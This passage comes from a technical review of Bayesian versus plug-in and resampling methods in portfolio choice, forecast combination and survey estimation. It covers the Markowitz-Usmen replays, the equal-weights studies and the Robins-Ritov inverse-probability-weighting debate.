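In *Bayes vs. Resampling*, Harvey, Liechty and Liechty (2008) argued that the Bayesian player had lost because of poor computation. Markowitz and Usmen had used importance sampling, which draws parameter values from a convenient distribution and then reweights them to represent the posterior. Harvey and colleagues instead used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard method that draws from the posterior directly.

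Importance sampling can be very inefficient when there are many parameters. Eight assets have 44 parameters: 8 means and 36 variances and covariances. Suppose the posterior is normal and independent in each parameter, and the convenient distribution is 20% too wide in every direction. Then 10,000 reweighted draws are about as accurate as 1,200 direct draws from the posterior. If the distribution is 50% too wide, they are about as accurate as three. An investor who maximises an average based on so few effective draws is partly fitting the portfolio to sampling error.

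Resampling had won everything in the original competition, but it did not in the replay with the new algorithm. Frahm describes the replay as a win for the Bayesian player, while Michaud and Michaud (2008), in *Defense of Markowitz-Usmen*, describe it as roughly a tie.

But the replay does not show how much of the change came from better computation, because Harvey and colleagues also changed the priors, as Frahm notes. The Michauds objected that the resampling player had changed too. In the original game it averaged portfolios of equal rank, but in the replay it averaged portfolios that were best for the same level of risk aversion. The Michauds say this method is noisier and needs many more simulations. The replay used 500 for resampling and 25,000 for the Bayesian estimates.

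The Michauds have a financial interest in this argument, but it is fair, and Harvey and colleagues had made the same complaint about the original game. A clean test would change one player's algorithm at a time and increase the number of simulations until the portfolios stabilized.

### A second game with a different score

Harvey and colleagues also proposed a new game, in which the investor chooses a portfolio for one period ahead. The Bayesian player always wins it. Harvey, Liechty and Liechty (2009) argue in an extended version of the paper, *Parameter Uncertainty in Asset Allocation*, that this game is much more relevant to the average investor.

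This game scores each portfolio by its posterior expected utility, calculated by averaging utility over next-period returns drawn from the posterior predictive distribution given the history. The Bayesian player chose the portfolio that maximises this quantity, so the player cannot lose except through computational error. The original game instead measured performance under the fixed truth that generated the history.

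The Michauds called the new game "essentially an in-sample test" and said that a referee who knows the true distribution should use that distribution. They are right that the game cannot reveal a bad prior, because the same prior determines both the portfolio and the score. However, the game does not treat the sample as the truth, since the predictive distribution partly allows for estimation error. The Michauds accept that the predictive distribution is the better forecast. It may also be the best guide available to a real investor, who has no referee.

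The proof of the main guarantee implies that the two scores would agree on average if the referee drew the truths from the Bayesian player's own prior. In simulations of this kind by Lai and colleagues, the Bayesian rule beat the plug-in rule. Markowitz and Usmen's referee could not have drawn the truths from a flat prior over an unlimited range, because such a prior is improper and cannot be sampled.

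Markowitz and Usmen had asked whether the resampling player violated Leonard Savage's axioms of rational choice, and if so, whether the player or the axioms were at fault. Frahm replies that the referee judged by long-run results under a known truth, whereas the axioms concern what is best given a person's own beliefs. Someone can satisfy the axioms and still do badly because their beliefs are wrong. Markowitz did not abandon the axioms, and still held in *Topics in Applied Investment Management* (2012) that a rational investor who does not know the odds maximises expected utility, using beliefs updated by Bayes' rule.

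### The sellers' own replication

New Frontier Advisors still advertises the 2003 result. Its *Michaud Optimization Tested* concludes from the 30 wins that a better optimiser matters more than better inputs. But the firm's own researchers later found a much less one-sided result.

Michaud and Esch simulated 20 truths from the same historical data and compared resampling with ordinary optimisation, leaving out the Bayesian step. Resampling mostly won for 13 truths, clearly lost for 6, and had a mixed result for one. It lost where diversification did not help. In one of those cases, French shares had the highest true return and American shares had nearly the same return with much less risk. The other six assets were far worse, but the resampled portfolios held more of them than the ordinary portfolios did.

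An exact flat-prior Bayesian is almost an ordinary optimiser, so this replication is a useful check on the 2003 result. If resampling beats ordinary optimisation for about 65% of truths, it would win for all ten truths only about 1% of the time. The comparison is rough, because Michaud and Esch judged portfolios across the whole range of risk instead of using three utility functions, but it suggests that something besides the merits of resampling contributed to its winning all ten times.

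Michaud and Esch suspect that the Bayesian procedure lost because it made the estimates of risk and return more dispersed. An exact calculation with a flat prior would have left the estimated means unchanged, so if they are right about the dispersion, computational error is the most likely cause. That error probably does not explain the whole result, though, because resampling also won for most of the truths in the replication, which involved no Bayesian calculation.

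### Tests on historical returns

Independent researchers have found little advantage for resampling in real markets. Herold and Maurer (2002), in *Portfolio choice and estimation risk*, compared resampling with ordinary optimisation and Jorion's shrinkage rule. Resampling did not improve on ordinary optimisation because the data were so noisy. Their 2006 study used a long history of American returns and a shorter one from the euro area. No method that assumed a fixed distribution of returns, Bayesian or resampling, beat simple strategies such as holding the whole market. But Herold and Maurer found that Bayesian methods with informative priors made portfolios more stable and reduced trading.

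Frahm reviews several other tests. Fletcher and Hillier found that resampling did slightly better than ordinary optimisation on share indices between 1983 and 2000, but the difference was not statistically significant. In Wolf's study of American shares, a rule using a shrinkage estimate of the covariances consistently did better than resampling. Kohli found no clear gain in returns from resampling, but portfolios were steadier and trading costs were lower.

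Frahm also explains why resampling might do better in simulations than in markets. In most simulations, past returns carry no information about whether next month will be better or worse than usual, so changes in the portfolio from one history to another are pure noise. An investor with some ability to forecast returns changes the portfolio for good reason, and averaging can remove those useful changes. Fletcher and Hillier's results fit this explanation, because resampling tended to improve the strategies that did not try to forecast and often worsened those that did.

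The Michauds reply, reasonably, that historical tests are unreliable because a good method can do badly in any one period. Suppose one method earns half a percentage point a year more than another, and the monthly difference between their returns has a standard deviation of one percentage point. The average difference would take about 190 years to reach two standard errors. The same problem applies to claims that resampling works in practice.

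## Why do equal weights so often do as well?

An investor who puts the same amount into each available asset makes no use of past returns. In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared this rule with 14 models of optimal portfolio choice on seven data sets. None of the models was consistently better. They also estimated that, in the American share market, the plug-in rule would need about 3,000 months of data to overtake equal weights with 25 assets and about 6,000 months with 50, whereas investors typically use 60 or 120 months.

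### Fourteen models and seven data sets

In *1/N*, a 2006 draft of the study, DeMiguel and colleagues tested the models on monthly returns for groups of shares, such as the sectors of the S&P 500, American industries and eight national markets. Each month, they estimated every model from the previous 120 months and recorded what its portfolio earned in the following month. They measured each portfolio's Sharpe ratio, certainty equivalent and turnover, the share of wealth the investor has to trade each month.

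The models included the plug-in rule, Jorion's shrinkage rule, Kan and Zhou's three-fund rule, several rules that ban short selling, and portfolios that minimise variance and ignore average returns. They also included Pástor and Stambaugh's model, in which a Bayesian investor's prior gives partial credence to a theory of how markets price risk.

| Monthly Sharpe ratio | Equal weights | Plug-in rule | Plug-in rule with hindsight |
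|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 sectors | 0.188 | 0.079 | 0.385 |
| National markets | 0.128 | −0.072 | 0.209 |
| Shares grouped by size and book value, plus four factors | 0.175 | −0.003 | 0.536 |

The last column shows the gain available to an investor who could use the whole sample to choose the portfolio, and the plug-in investor got none of that gain.

The Bayesian models did little better. Jorion's rule had a lower Sharpe ratio than equal weights on every data set but one, which had only three assets. Pástor and Stambaugh's rule had a lower ratio on all of them, significantly so on three. The strongest competitors did not use average returns. Minimum-variance portfolios without short selling had higher Sharpe ratios than equal weights on four of the six data sets reported, though most of the differences were not significant.

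DeMiguel and colleagues left out the flat-prior Bayesian portfolio because, with 120 months of data, its performance was "virtually indistinguishable" from that of the plug-in portfolio. The flat prior changes only the scale of the risky weights, and their main comparison rescales every portfolio so that those weights add up to one. The two portfolios are therefore identical in that comparison, and the results reported for the plug-in portfolio also apply to the flat-prior Bayesian one.

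The rescaling does exaggerate the failure. If an investor's long and short positions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum makes every weight enormous. On the industry data, the plug-in weights ranged from about −3.8 million per cent to almost +1 million per cent, positions nobody would hold. But DeMiguel and colleagues also tested portfolios that include cash, and the results were qualitatively similar.

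They give a simple example of how estimation errors produce extreme portfolios. Two assets each have a true average return of 8% a year and a volatility of 20%, and their correlation is 0.99, so the best split is half and half. If the investor estimates the first asset's average return at 9% instead of 8%, the plug-in rule puts 635% of wealth into the first asset and −535% into the second.

### A fixed rule has bias but no variance

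Equal weights don't depend on the data, so in the previous section's terms they have no variance and all their loss comes from bias.

If short selling is allowed, the best fraction to put in the first of the two shares from that section is $\tfrac12+d$, where $d$ is the difference between their mean returns in percentage points a month. After 200 months the estimate of $d$ has a standard error of 0.5. Holding a fraction $w$ instead of the best fraction $w^*$ loses $50(w-w^*)^2$ hundredths of a percentage point a month. Equal weights therefore lose $50d^2$, and the plug-in rule loses $50\times0.5^2=12.5$ on average, whatever $d$ is. The Bayesian in the last column has the same prior as in the earlier example and halves the estimate of $d$.

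| True difference $d$ | Equal weights | Plug-in rule | Bayesian who expects similar means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.25 | 3.1 | 12.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.3 |
| 1.0 | 50 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Average over the Bayesian's prior | 12.5 | 12.5 | 6.3 |

Equal weights beat the plug-in rule whenever the true difference is smaller than the standard error of its estimate. In share markets, this can remain the case for a very long time. If one share returns 0.1 percentage points a month more than the other (1.2 points a year), the investor needs 5,000 months of data to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

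If the informative prior is correct, the Bayesian who uses it has half the average loss of either rival. But when the truth is held fixed, equal weights still have the lowest loss if $d$ is below about 0.29, and the plug-in rule has the lowest loss if $d$ is above about 0.87.

With $N$ assets the comparison has the same form. If the investor knows the covariances but has to estimate the means from $M$ months, DeMiguel and colleagues show that equal weights have the lower expected loss when

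$$S_*^2-S_{ew}^2<\frac{N}{M}$$

Here $S_*$ is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and $S_{ew}$ that of the equally weighted one. The left side measures the bias of equal weights, and the right side measures the variance from estimating $N$ means. For the American market, the monthly Sharpe ratios are 0.15 and 0.12. With 25 assets, the plug-in rule needs $25/0.0081$ months of data, or about 257 years, to beat equal weights. With 50 assets, it needs twice as much. If the Sharpe ratios are 0.40 and 0.20, it needs only 208 months, or about 17 years, for 25 assets. Estimating the covariances as well increases the amount of data needed.

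The formula slightly favors equal weights because it assumes that the investor divides wealth between cash and the equally weighted portfolio in the best proportion, which depends on the unknown parameters.

Why is the bias of equal weights so small? A similar argument to the one about flat minima in the third section applies. *The Mathematics of Heuristic Portfolio Optimization (HPO)* (2026) points out that when a market is close to one in which a simple rule is exactly right, the rule gives up very little, whereas an optimiser accepts large swings in its weights in pursuit of small gains. (Equal weights are also the limit of some robust rules as uncertainty becomes extreme.)

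### Mixing equal weights with estimated ones

An investor does not have to choose between the two. Tu and Zhou (2011), in *Markowitz meets Talmud*, hold a mixture, with a fraction $\delta$ in an estimated portfolio and the rest in equal weights. (The title refers to Talmudic advice to divide one's wealth into three equal parts.) If $\pi_1$ is the loss of equal weights from bias and $\pi_2$ is the loss of an unbiased estimated rule from variance, the mixture loses $(1-\delta)^2\pi_1+\delta^2\pi_2$, and the best fraction is

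$$\delta^*=\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_1+\pi_2}$$

Mixing the two rules helps much more in some markets than in others. When their losses are equal, as at $d=0.5$ in the example, the best mixture puts half into each and has half the loss of either. In the American case with known covariances, 25 assets and 120 months, the best mixture puts less than 4% into the plug-in portfolio and reduces the loss of equal weights by less than 4%.

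In practice $\delta^*$ is also unknown, so Tu and Zhou estimated it from the data. They simulated 10,000 return histories of 120 months for 25 assets and assumed an investor with a risk aversion of 3. In one simulated market, a single factor, the market as a whole, explained all differences in average returns. In the other, three factors left differences of up to two percentage points a year in either direction unexplained.

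| Certainty equivalent, % a year | One factor | Three factors plus unexplained differences |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.89 | 3.85 |
| Plug-in rule | −85.72 | −81.09 |
| Jorion's rule | −12.85 | −7.85 |
| Equal weights mixed with Jorion's rule | 1.42 | 5.79 |
| Equal weights mixed with Kan and Zhou's rule | 3.71 | 5.09 |
| Means and covariances known | 4.17 | 14.60 |

The one-factor market matches one of DeMiguel and colleagues' simulations. In it, equal weights come within 0.28 points of the best possible result, so no estimated rule could beat them by more than that. Part of this success comes from the choice of risk aversion, since a fully invested, equally weighted portfolio happens to carry about the right amount of risk for this investor. With a risk aversion of 1, equal weights achieve only 6.63% of a possible 12.50%, though they still beat the unmixed rules at 120 months.

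On real returns, again with 120-month windows, the mixture of equal weights and Kan and Zhou's rule beat equal weights alone on five of seven data sets. For 49 industries and three factors, its certainty equivalent was 8.5% a year, compared with 5.1% for equal weights and −17.8% for Kan and Zhou's rule alone. Equal weights did better on the smaller set of industries and on the national markets.

Most of the rules Tu and Zhou tested are refined plug-in rules. Jorion's has a Bayesian motivation, but it estimates its prior from the same returns. None is a full Bayesian rule with a prior the investor stated in advance.

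### Later tests on market data

Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, attribute the 2009 study's result to its design, which in their view concentrated on portfolios with high estimation risk and extreme turnover. They propose two rules that require fewer estimates. One weights each asset by the inverse of its recent variance, and the other by its recent average return divided by its variance. Neither uses correlations, so a small error cannot produce the huge offsetting positions of the two-asset example. They report that both rules beat equal weights even with high transaction costs. Both are plug-in rules, so their success is evidence for estimating fewer quantities, but not direct evidence about averaging over a posterior.

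*The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark* (Gelmini and Uberti, 2024) repeated the original test on data up to 2023. No model consistently beat equal weights, but the number of significant wins over them rose from 5 to 19 on the Sharpe ratio and from 2 to 12 on the certainty equivalent. The 19 wins came from 72 comparisons at a 10% significance level, so chance alone would produce about seven if every model were exactly as good as equal weights. Gelmini and Uberti attribute the increase to greater volatility in recent markets.

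Jorion's rule did much better than equal weights on some of these data and much worse on others. On the shares grouped by size and book value with four factors, its monthly Sharpe ratio was 0.458, compared with 0.194 for equal weights. On the industries it was 0.066, compared with 0.221. When Gelmini and Uberti let the estimation period grow instead of keeping it at 120 months, the rule's ratio on the industries rose to 0.396, as one would expect if variance had been the problem.

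Unlike these studies, *Bayesian Parametric Portfolio Policies* (Herculano, 2026) isolates the value of averaging over a posterior. The investor holds the market and adds positions in five factors, such as value and momentum. The size of each position depends on 242 predictors, so the investor must estimate 1,215 coefficients from 120 months of data. With the same prior and data, one version of the strategy uses the coefficients at the peak of the posterior, and the other averages each position over the posterior.

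Averaging matters here because Herculano caps each position at 0.6 before averaging. The positions are linear in the coefficients, so without the cap averaging would change almost nothing, as in the certainty-equivalence problems of the third section. If the posterior for an uncapped position is centred on 1 but very wide, many draws are negative, and the average of the capped draws falls well below 0.6, while the peak version would hold the full 0.6.

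Before trading costs, the annual Sharpe ratio was 1.242 with averaging and 1.211 without it. A nearly constant allocation that ignored the predictors achieved 1.193. These differences were not statistically significant. After trading costs, the nearly constant allocation had the highest ratio at 1.136, compared with 1.043 with averaging and 0.992 without it. Adding a penalty on trading to the averaged policy brought its ratio to 1.118, close to that of the nearly constant allocation.

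Averaging worked mainly by shrinking the positions. Multiplying the peak version's positions by 0.4 gave a gain from timing of 2.05 percentage points a year, compared with 2.08 for averaging, although Herculano could find that multiplier only with hindsight. The study has no equally weighted benchmark, and it does not strictly test the Bayesian rule because its posterior uses past utility in place of a likelihood. Still, of these studies, it comes closest to directly comparing averaging with plugging in.

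### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists often combine several forecasts of the same quantity. Bates and Granger showed in 1969 how to choose the weights that minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error. Yet a simple average frequently beats the estimated weights, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle.

Suppose ten unbiased forecasts have independent, normally distributed errors, five with a variance of 1 and five with a variance of 1.5. The best weights give each of the more accurate forecasts 1.5 times the weight of each of the others, and the combined error has a variance of 0.120. A simple average has a variance of 0.125, about 4% more.

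An analyst who estimates the full covariance matrix of $N$ forecasts from $n$ past rounds raises the variance above its minimum by a fraction $(N-1)/(n-N)$ on average. With ten forecasts, this fraction falls below 4% only after about 226 rounds, or more than 56 years of quarterly forecasts. With two forecasts, one of each kind, 26 rounds would be enough.

In the puzzle, equal weights are usually compared with a plug-in rule. A flat-prior Bayesian would do no better than that rule in this example, because the flat prior again changes only the scale of the covariance matrix. An analyst whose prior favoured similar forecasters would shrink the estimated weights towards equality, and could do better than with either the estimated weights or equal ones.

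Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* that equal weights have the lowest variance exactly when the all-ones vector is an eigenvector of the error covariance matrix, a condition they call the "Golden Criterion". This means that every row of the matrix has the same sum, so each forecast's error has the same covariance with the average error. The forecasts need not be equally accurate, since a more accurate forecast can be more strongly correlated with the others. According to Feng, Huang and colleagues, *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* shows that equal portfolio weights also become optimal in a one-factor market as the number of assets grows, provided the remaining risks can be diversified away.

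Equal weights have no bias when the Golden Criterion holds, so an estimated rule cannot improve on them. They may still beat an estimated rule when the criterion fails, as in the ten-forecast example, where the row sums are 1 and 1.5.

Feng, Huang and colleagues tested a mixture of equal and estimated weights on forecasts of American share returns from 13 economic and financial predictors between 1996 and 2019. For forecasts one month ahead, their method put nearly all the weight on the equal average. It reduced the squared forecast error by up to 5.4% compared with forecasting the historical average, while both the equal and the fully optimised weights did worse than the historical average. At horizons of 12 and 24 months, a version of the optimised weights performed best. The gains shrank when they extended the data to the end of 2024.

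### Simple rules in psychology and marketing

Psychologists had found the same pattern decades earlier. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes compared regression with a rule that puts all the predictors on the same scale, orients each so that higher values predict better outcomes, and adds them up. For 90 graduate students at the University of Illinois, the equal-weight sum of ten variables had a correlation of 0.60 with their actual grades, compared with 0.57 for regression weights applied to students who had not been used to estimate them. For faculty ratings of students at the University of Oregon, the correlations were 0.48 and 0.38.

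Regression did better than equal weights at distinguishing psychotic from neurotic patients (0.46 against 0.34). That study had 861 patients, so the regression weights had much less variance.

Equal weights lose little accuracy here because different weighted sums of the same predictors are usually very similar. If the best weights for two uncorrelated predictors are 0.6 and 0.4, the equally weighted sum still has a correlation of 0.98 with the best one. Positive correlations between the predictors make the sums even more alike. But someone has to choose the predictors and know whether each should raise or lower the prediction. The regression in Dawes's comparison did not use this prior knowledge.

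The competing method was a plug-in rule. A Bayesian with a flat prior would again have made the same predictions, because a flat prior makes the posterior mean of each coefficient in an ordinary linear regression equal to the least-squares estimate.

In *Homo Heuristicus* (2009), Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton extended the argument to rules that ignore most of the predictors. One such rule is "take-the-best". To judge which of two cities is larger, a person checks the most reliable cue first, perhaps whether one is a capital. If that cue separates the cities, the person decides on it alone, and otherwise moves on to the next cue. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein published a comparison on 20 data sets in 1999. Regression was right in 77% of the cases used to fit it, and take-the-best in 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Counting the cues for and against,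 with equal weights, scored 69%.

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain such results by bias and variance. Take-the-best has to estimate the order of the cues, but an order is easier to estimate than a full set of weights. They also discuss tests of take-the-best against nearest-neighbour methods and decision trees. Like regression, these methods fit one model and act on it rather than averaging over a posterior, so we cannot tell from the results how a Bayesian with an informative prior would have done.

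In *Instant Customer Base Analysis* (2008), Markus Wuebben and Florian von Wangenheim compared a rule of thumb with a model closer to a Bayesian one, testing how well each identified customers who were still active. The rule, which managers used, classifies customers as inactive if they have not bought anything for a certain time, such as nine months. The Pareto/NBD model assumes that each customer buys at random at a personal rate until dropping out at a random time. For an apparel retailer, the rule classified 83% of customers correctly and the model 75%. For an airline, the figures were 77% and 74%, and for an online CD seller both were 77%.

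The model is partly Bayesian. To calculate the probability that a customer is still active, the analyst uses empirical Bayes, averaging over that customer's unknown rates but using fixed estimates of the four parameters that describe how the rates vary across customers.

Estimation variance is therefore a poor explanation for the model's worse performance, since thousands of customers are plenty for estimating four numbers. One likelier cause is that the model predicts whether someone is still a customer, whereas the test checked whether they bought anything in the following 40 weeks or so. Someone who is certainly still a customer but buys only once every two years, on average, has just a 32% chance of doing so. The other possibility is that real customers do not behave as the model assumes, in which case more data would not help. The model did, however, predict the customer base's total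 purchases better than the rule of thumb did.

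## Can a Bayesian rule fail when the unknown is very high-dimensional?

When the unknown is a function of thousands of variables, a Bayesian rule can assign high probability to a wrong answer, even with a correct likelihood, a proper prior and a large sample. Stein had earlier shown that a flat prior can fail with as few as three unknown means. The best-known high-dimensional example comes from a 1997 paper by James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov. Statisticians still argue about it, partly because the rule that beats the Bayesian one is just a weighted average.

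### A survey with known recording probabilities

*Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) describes one version of the problem. Each of $n$ people has a long list of covariates $X$, such as age, income and medical history, and an outcome $Y$ that is either 1 (success) or 0. Measuring the outcome is expensive, so a researcher records it for only some people. The researcher records the outcome of a person with covariates $x$ with probability $g(x)$, and knows $g$ exactly because it is part of the survey's design. The variable $R$ is 1 if the researcher records the outcome and 0 otherwise. Among people with the same covariates, $R$ and $Y$ are independent.

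The unknown is the function $\theta(x)$, the probability of success for someone with covariates $x$. The task is to estimate its average over the population, $\psi=E[\theta(X)]$. Robins and Wasserman suggest imagining 100,000 covariates and 1,000 people.

The likelihood is

$$p(D\mid\theta)=\prod_{i=1}^n g(X_i)^{R_i}\big(1-g(X_i)\big)^{1-R_i}\;\times\prod_{i:\,R_i=1}\theta(X_i)^{Y_i}\big(1-\theta(X_i)\big)^{1-Y_i}$$

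The first product does not contain $\theta$, so it cancels in Bayes' formula. The posterior is therefore the same whatever the recording probabilities were, unless the prior for $\theta$ depends on $g$.

### Weighting by the inverse of the probability

If a person had a one in ten chance of being recorded, there are on average nine similar people whose outcomes are missing, so that person's outcome should count ten times. This is the idea behind inverse probability weighting, which Horvitz and Thompson formalised in 1952:

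$$\hat\psi=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{R_iY_i}{g(X_i)}$$

For someone with covariates $x$, the product $RY$ equals 1 with probability $g(x)\theta(x)$. So $RY/g(x)$ has mean $\theta(x)$, and the estimate is unbiased for every function $\theta$. The variance of one term is $E[\theta(X)/g(X)]-\psi^2$, which is at most $1/\delta$ if no recording probability is below $\delta$. The standard error is then at most $1/\sqrt{n\delta}$. With 10,000 people and recording probabilities of at least 0.1, the standard error is at most about 0.032, however many covariates there are.

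Robins and Wasserman also give a guarantee that holds exactly at every sample size. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, the error is no larger than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n\delta^2}}$$

which is 0.136 in the same example for $\alpha=0.05$.

They concede that the simple estimate has faults. It can exceed 1, and it ignores everything about the covariates except $g$. It can also be very noisy, since one success with a recording probability of 0.001 counts as a thousand successes. A common improvement, due to Hájek, divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) uses the random recording indicators themselves to cancel part of the noise.

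### Two groups hidden among thousands of covariates

Suppose the 10,000 people belong to two equally large groups.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Success rate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Recording probability | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Expected records | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Expected recorded successes | 4,050 | 50 | 4,100 |

The true mean is 0.5, but the mean of the recorded outcomes is 4,100/5,000, or 0.82. Inverse weighting gives $(4{,}050/0.9+50/0.1)/10{,}000=0.5$, with a standard error of about 0.009.

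If a Bayesian knew which group each person was in, the posterior would put the success rates near 0.9 and 0.1, and their average near 0.5. The problem arises when membership depends on the covariates in a complicated way that the prior does not single out. Twenty yes-or-no covariates divide people into about a million cells. If the cells are equally common, only about 50 pairs among the 10,000 people share a cell, and with 40 covariates there would almost certainly be none.

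The Bayesian must therefore estimate the success rate in nearly every cell without any data from it. If the prior treats the cells as independent and fixes the mean of each at 0.5, the estimate stays at 0.5, which is right here only by luck. With a more sensible prior, the Bayesian would estimate the general level from the data. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, uses a prior in which individual success rates come from a Beta distribution with an unknown mean. The posterior for that mean concentrates on the mean of the recorded outcomes, which becomes the estimate for everyone whose outcome is missing. In the two-group case, the Bayesian would be about 95% sure that the answer lies between 0.81 and 0.83.

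Smoothing predicts a missing outcome from people with similar covariates. It does not help much here, because in high dimensions nobody is very similar to anyone else. Ritov illustrates this with a million random points in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1. From a typical point, all the others are between about 1 and 1.7 away. Averaging over people who are all about equally far away gives a prediction near the overall recorded mean of 0.82. A prior that assumed only a few covariates matter could do better if that assumption were true and the prior included the right ones. Robins and Wasserman argue that the smoothness needed grows with the number of covariates, and that imposing that much introduces a large bias.

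The recorded mean is the better estimate when success rates are unrelated to recording probabilities. If both groups had a success rate of 0.5, its standard error would be 0.007, compared with 0.016 for simple inverse weighting. But inverse weighting becomes more accurate once the groups' success rates differ by about 3.5 percentage points. With a million people, a difference of about 0.35 points would be enough, because a larger sample reduces the noise but not the bias.

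### Why any rule that ignores the probabilities fails

Robins and Ritov proved that no estimate that ignores $g$ can be uniformly consistent. An estimate is uniformly consistent if a single sample size is large enough to bring it close to the truth with high probability for every $\theta$ and $g$ that the model allows. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that this result puts good performance at fixed values of $\theta$ and $g$ in conflict with the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence in the data about a parameter is in its likelihood function.

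Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, give a short proof that needs only one covariate, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Divide that range into tiny intervals, so many that no two people fall in the same one. In each interval, $g$ is 0.75 on one half and 0.25 on the other, and which half is higher varies unpredictably. Now compare two possible worlds:

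- In the first, everyone has a success rate of 0.625, so $\psi=0.625$.
- In the second, each person's success rate equals their recording probability, so $\psi=0.5$.

In both worlds, half the people have recorded outcomes, and 62.5% of those outcomes are successes. In the second world, this share is $(0.75^2+0.25^2)/(0.75+0.25)$. Someone who does not use $g$ sees the same kind of data in both worlds, so their estimate cannot be close to the truth in both, whereas inverse weighting gives the right answer in each.

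The same argument applies to medical trials, with $g$ as the probability of receiving the treatment. In a randomised trial the researchers set this probability, so they can always construct an unbiased estimate. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) treats this as an advantage over observational studies, where $g$ is unknown and may be a complicated function of many covariates.

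### Sims's reply and "frequentist pursuit"

Larry Wasserman included a simplified version of the problem in a 2004 textbook, and the economist Christopher Sims wrote a reply. According to Robins and Wasserman, Sims proposed two solutions. One is to assume that $\theta$ is smooth, which they reject for the reason given above. The other is to discard the original data, keep only the weighted outcomes $R_iY_i/g(X_i)$, and do a Bayesian analysis of those. Robins and Wasserman agree that this works, as does a suitable prior that depends on $g$. But they call it a "Pyrrhic victory", because the analyst has chosen the model or prior to reproduce the non-Bayesian answer, a practice they call "frequentist pursuit".

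*Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors* (2019) objects that the textbook version never clearly specifies the prior, and proposes a Beta distribution whose parameters have their own prior. The criticism is fair, but the paper simplifies the problem by removing the missing outcomes. Ritov's calculation shows that when they are put back, a prior of this kind leads to the mean of the recorded outcomes.

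Robins and Wasserman think a prior that depends on $g$ would not be an honest statement of belief. A Bayesian could first ask the survey's designer for everything the designer knows about $\theta$, and learning $g$ after that should not change the Bayesian's beliefs about $\theta$. Ritov and colleagues give the example of a university that uses its records to decide which students to survey in depth about their academic interests. A statistician who only wants to know how many students are firstborn has no obvious reason to revise any beliefs after seeing the sampling plan.

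But the functions themselves can be related even when their priors are independent. Someone may be certain that both $\theta$ and $g$ rise with age, and still learn nothing about how steeply one rises from how steeply the other does.

Ritov and colleagues constructed a prior that reproduces inverse weighting. It gives a person with recording probability $g$ an expected success rate of

$$\frac{e^{\tau/g}}{1+e^{\tau/g}}$$

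with $\tau$ unknown. In the two-group case the data lead to $\tau=0$. This puts the overall mean at 0.5, which is correct, but it also puts the success rate of each group at 0.5, when the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1. Ritov and colleagues warn of exactly this kind of failure, in which a prior built for one question gives bad answers to others.

A less contrived prior gives each level of recording probability its own unknown success rate. In the example, this prior gets both the group rates and the overall mean right. Ritov shows that with a limited number of levels, the resulting estimate is approximately the inverse-weighted one, but argues that the prior still could not express the beliefs of someone who thinks recording probability and success rate are unrelated. Ritov argues that such a person could honestly allow for a weak relationship, but not an unrestricted one.

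### What independence assumes about selection bias

The strongest reply to this comes from Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*. Linero asks what the supposedly neutral prior implies about the selection bias, the difference between the average outcome among recorded people and the average among everyone:

$$\Delta=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(\theta(X),g(X)\big)}{E[g(X)]}$$

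In the two-group case this is $0.16/0.5=0.32$. If there are instead a million equally common cells, half with a recording probability of 0.9 and half with 0.1, and each cell's success rate has an independent uniform prior, then $\Delta$ has prior mean zero and standard deviation $0.231/\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}$, or about 0.0002. The true selection bias of 0.32 is then more than a thousand standard deviations from the prior mean, even though the prior favors no particular success rate in any cell.

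Linero calls this "prior dogmatism" and finds it in several common models. In a linear regression with independent normal priors on the coefficients, the prior variance of the selection bias shrinks in proportion to one over the number of covariates. This is hard to defend as a belief, because measuring more covariates does not change the selection bias. More data do not correct the error if the number of covariates grows as fast as the number of people. Strong correlations between the covariates reduce the problem.

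Linero's remedy is a prior that lets the coefficients that predict the outcome shift by an unknown amount towards those that predict selection. A simulation with 200 people and 1,000 covariates compared this corrected prior with the independent prior for estimating the effect of an exposure, such as the dose of a drug. With moderate selection, the independent prior's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 12% of the time and its typical error was 0.25, compared with 95% and 0.11 for the corrected prior. With strong selection, the independent prior's intervals never contained the true effect. With no systematic selection, however, the independent prior had the smaller error, 0.08 against 0.11.

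This answers much of the charge of frequentist pursuit. The independent prior contradicts what a person who worries about selection bias believes, and a prior that depends on $g$ can express that belief. Ritov's objection still applies to someone who sincerely expects no relationship, like the statistician counting firstborn students.

Harmeling and Toussaint argued in 2007 that if $\theta$ and $g$ arise independently, a strong accidental correlation between them is very unlikely. Ritov and colleagues reply that this depends on how the two vary. For example, two independent random walks often have a correlation far from zero, no matter how long they are, because each tends to drift in one direction.

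They demonstrate this with two unrelated images, a simulated jet of fluid and a lumbar spine. They added noise to the first and estimated its pixels with a Bayesian rule that treated them as independent. This cut the squared error per pixel by about 65%. They then estimated a weighted sum of the pixels, using the brightness of the spine image as the weights. The typical error in this sum was 19.0 with the Bayesian estimates and 1.04 with the raw noisy pixels. The images happened to be correlated, so small biases in the pixel estimates added up instead of cancelling.

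### Including the truth in the prior's support

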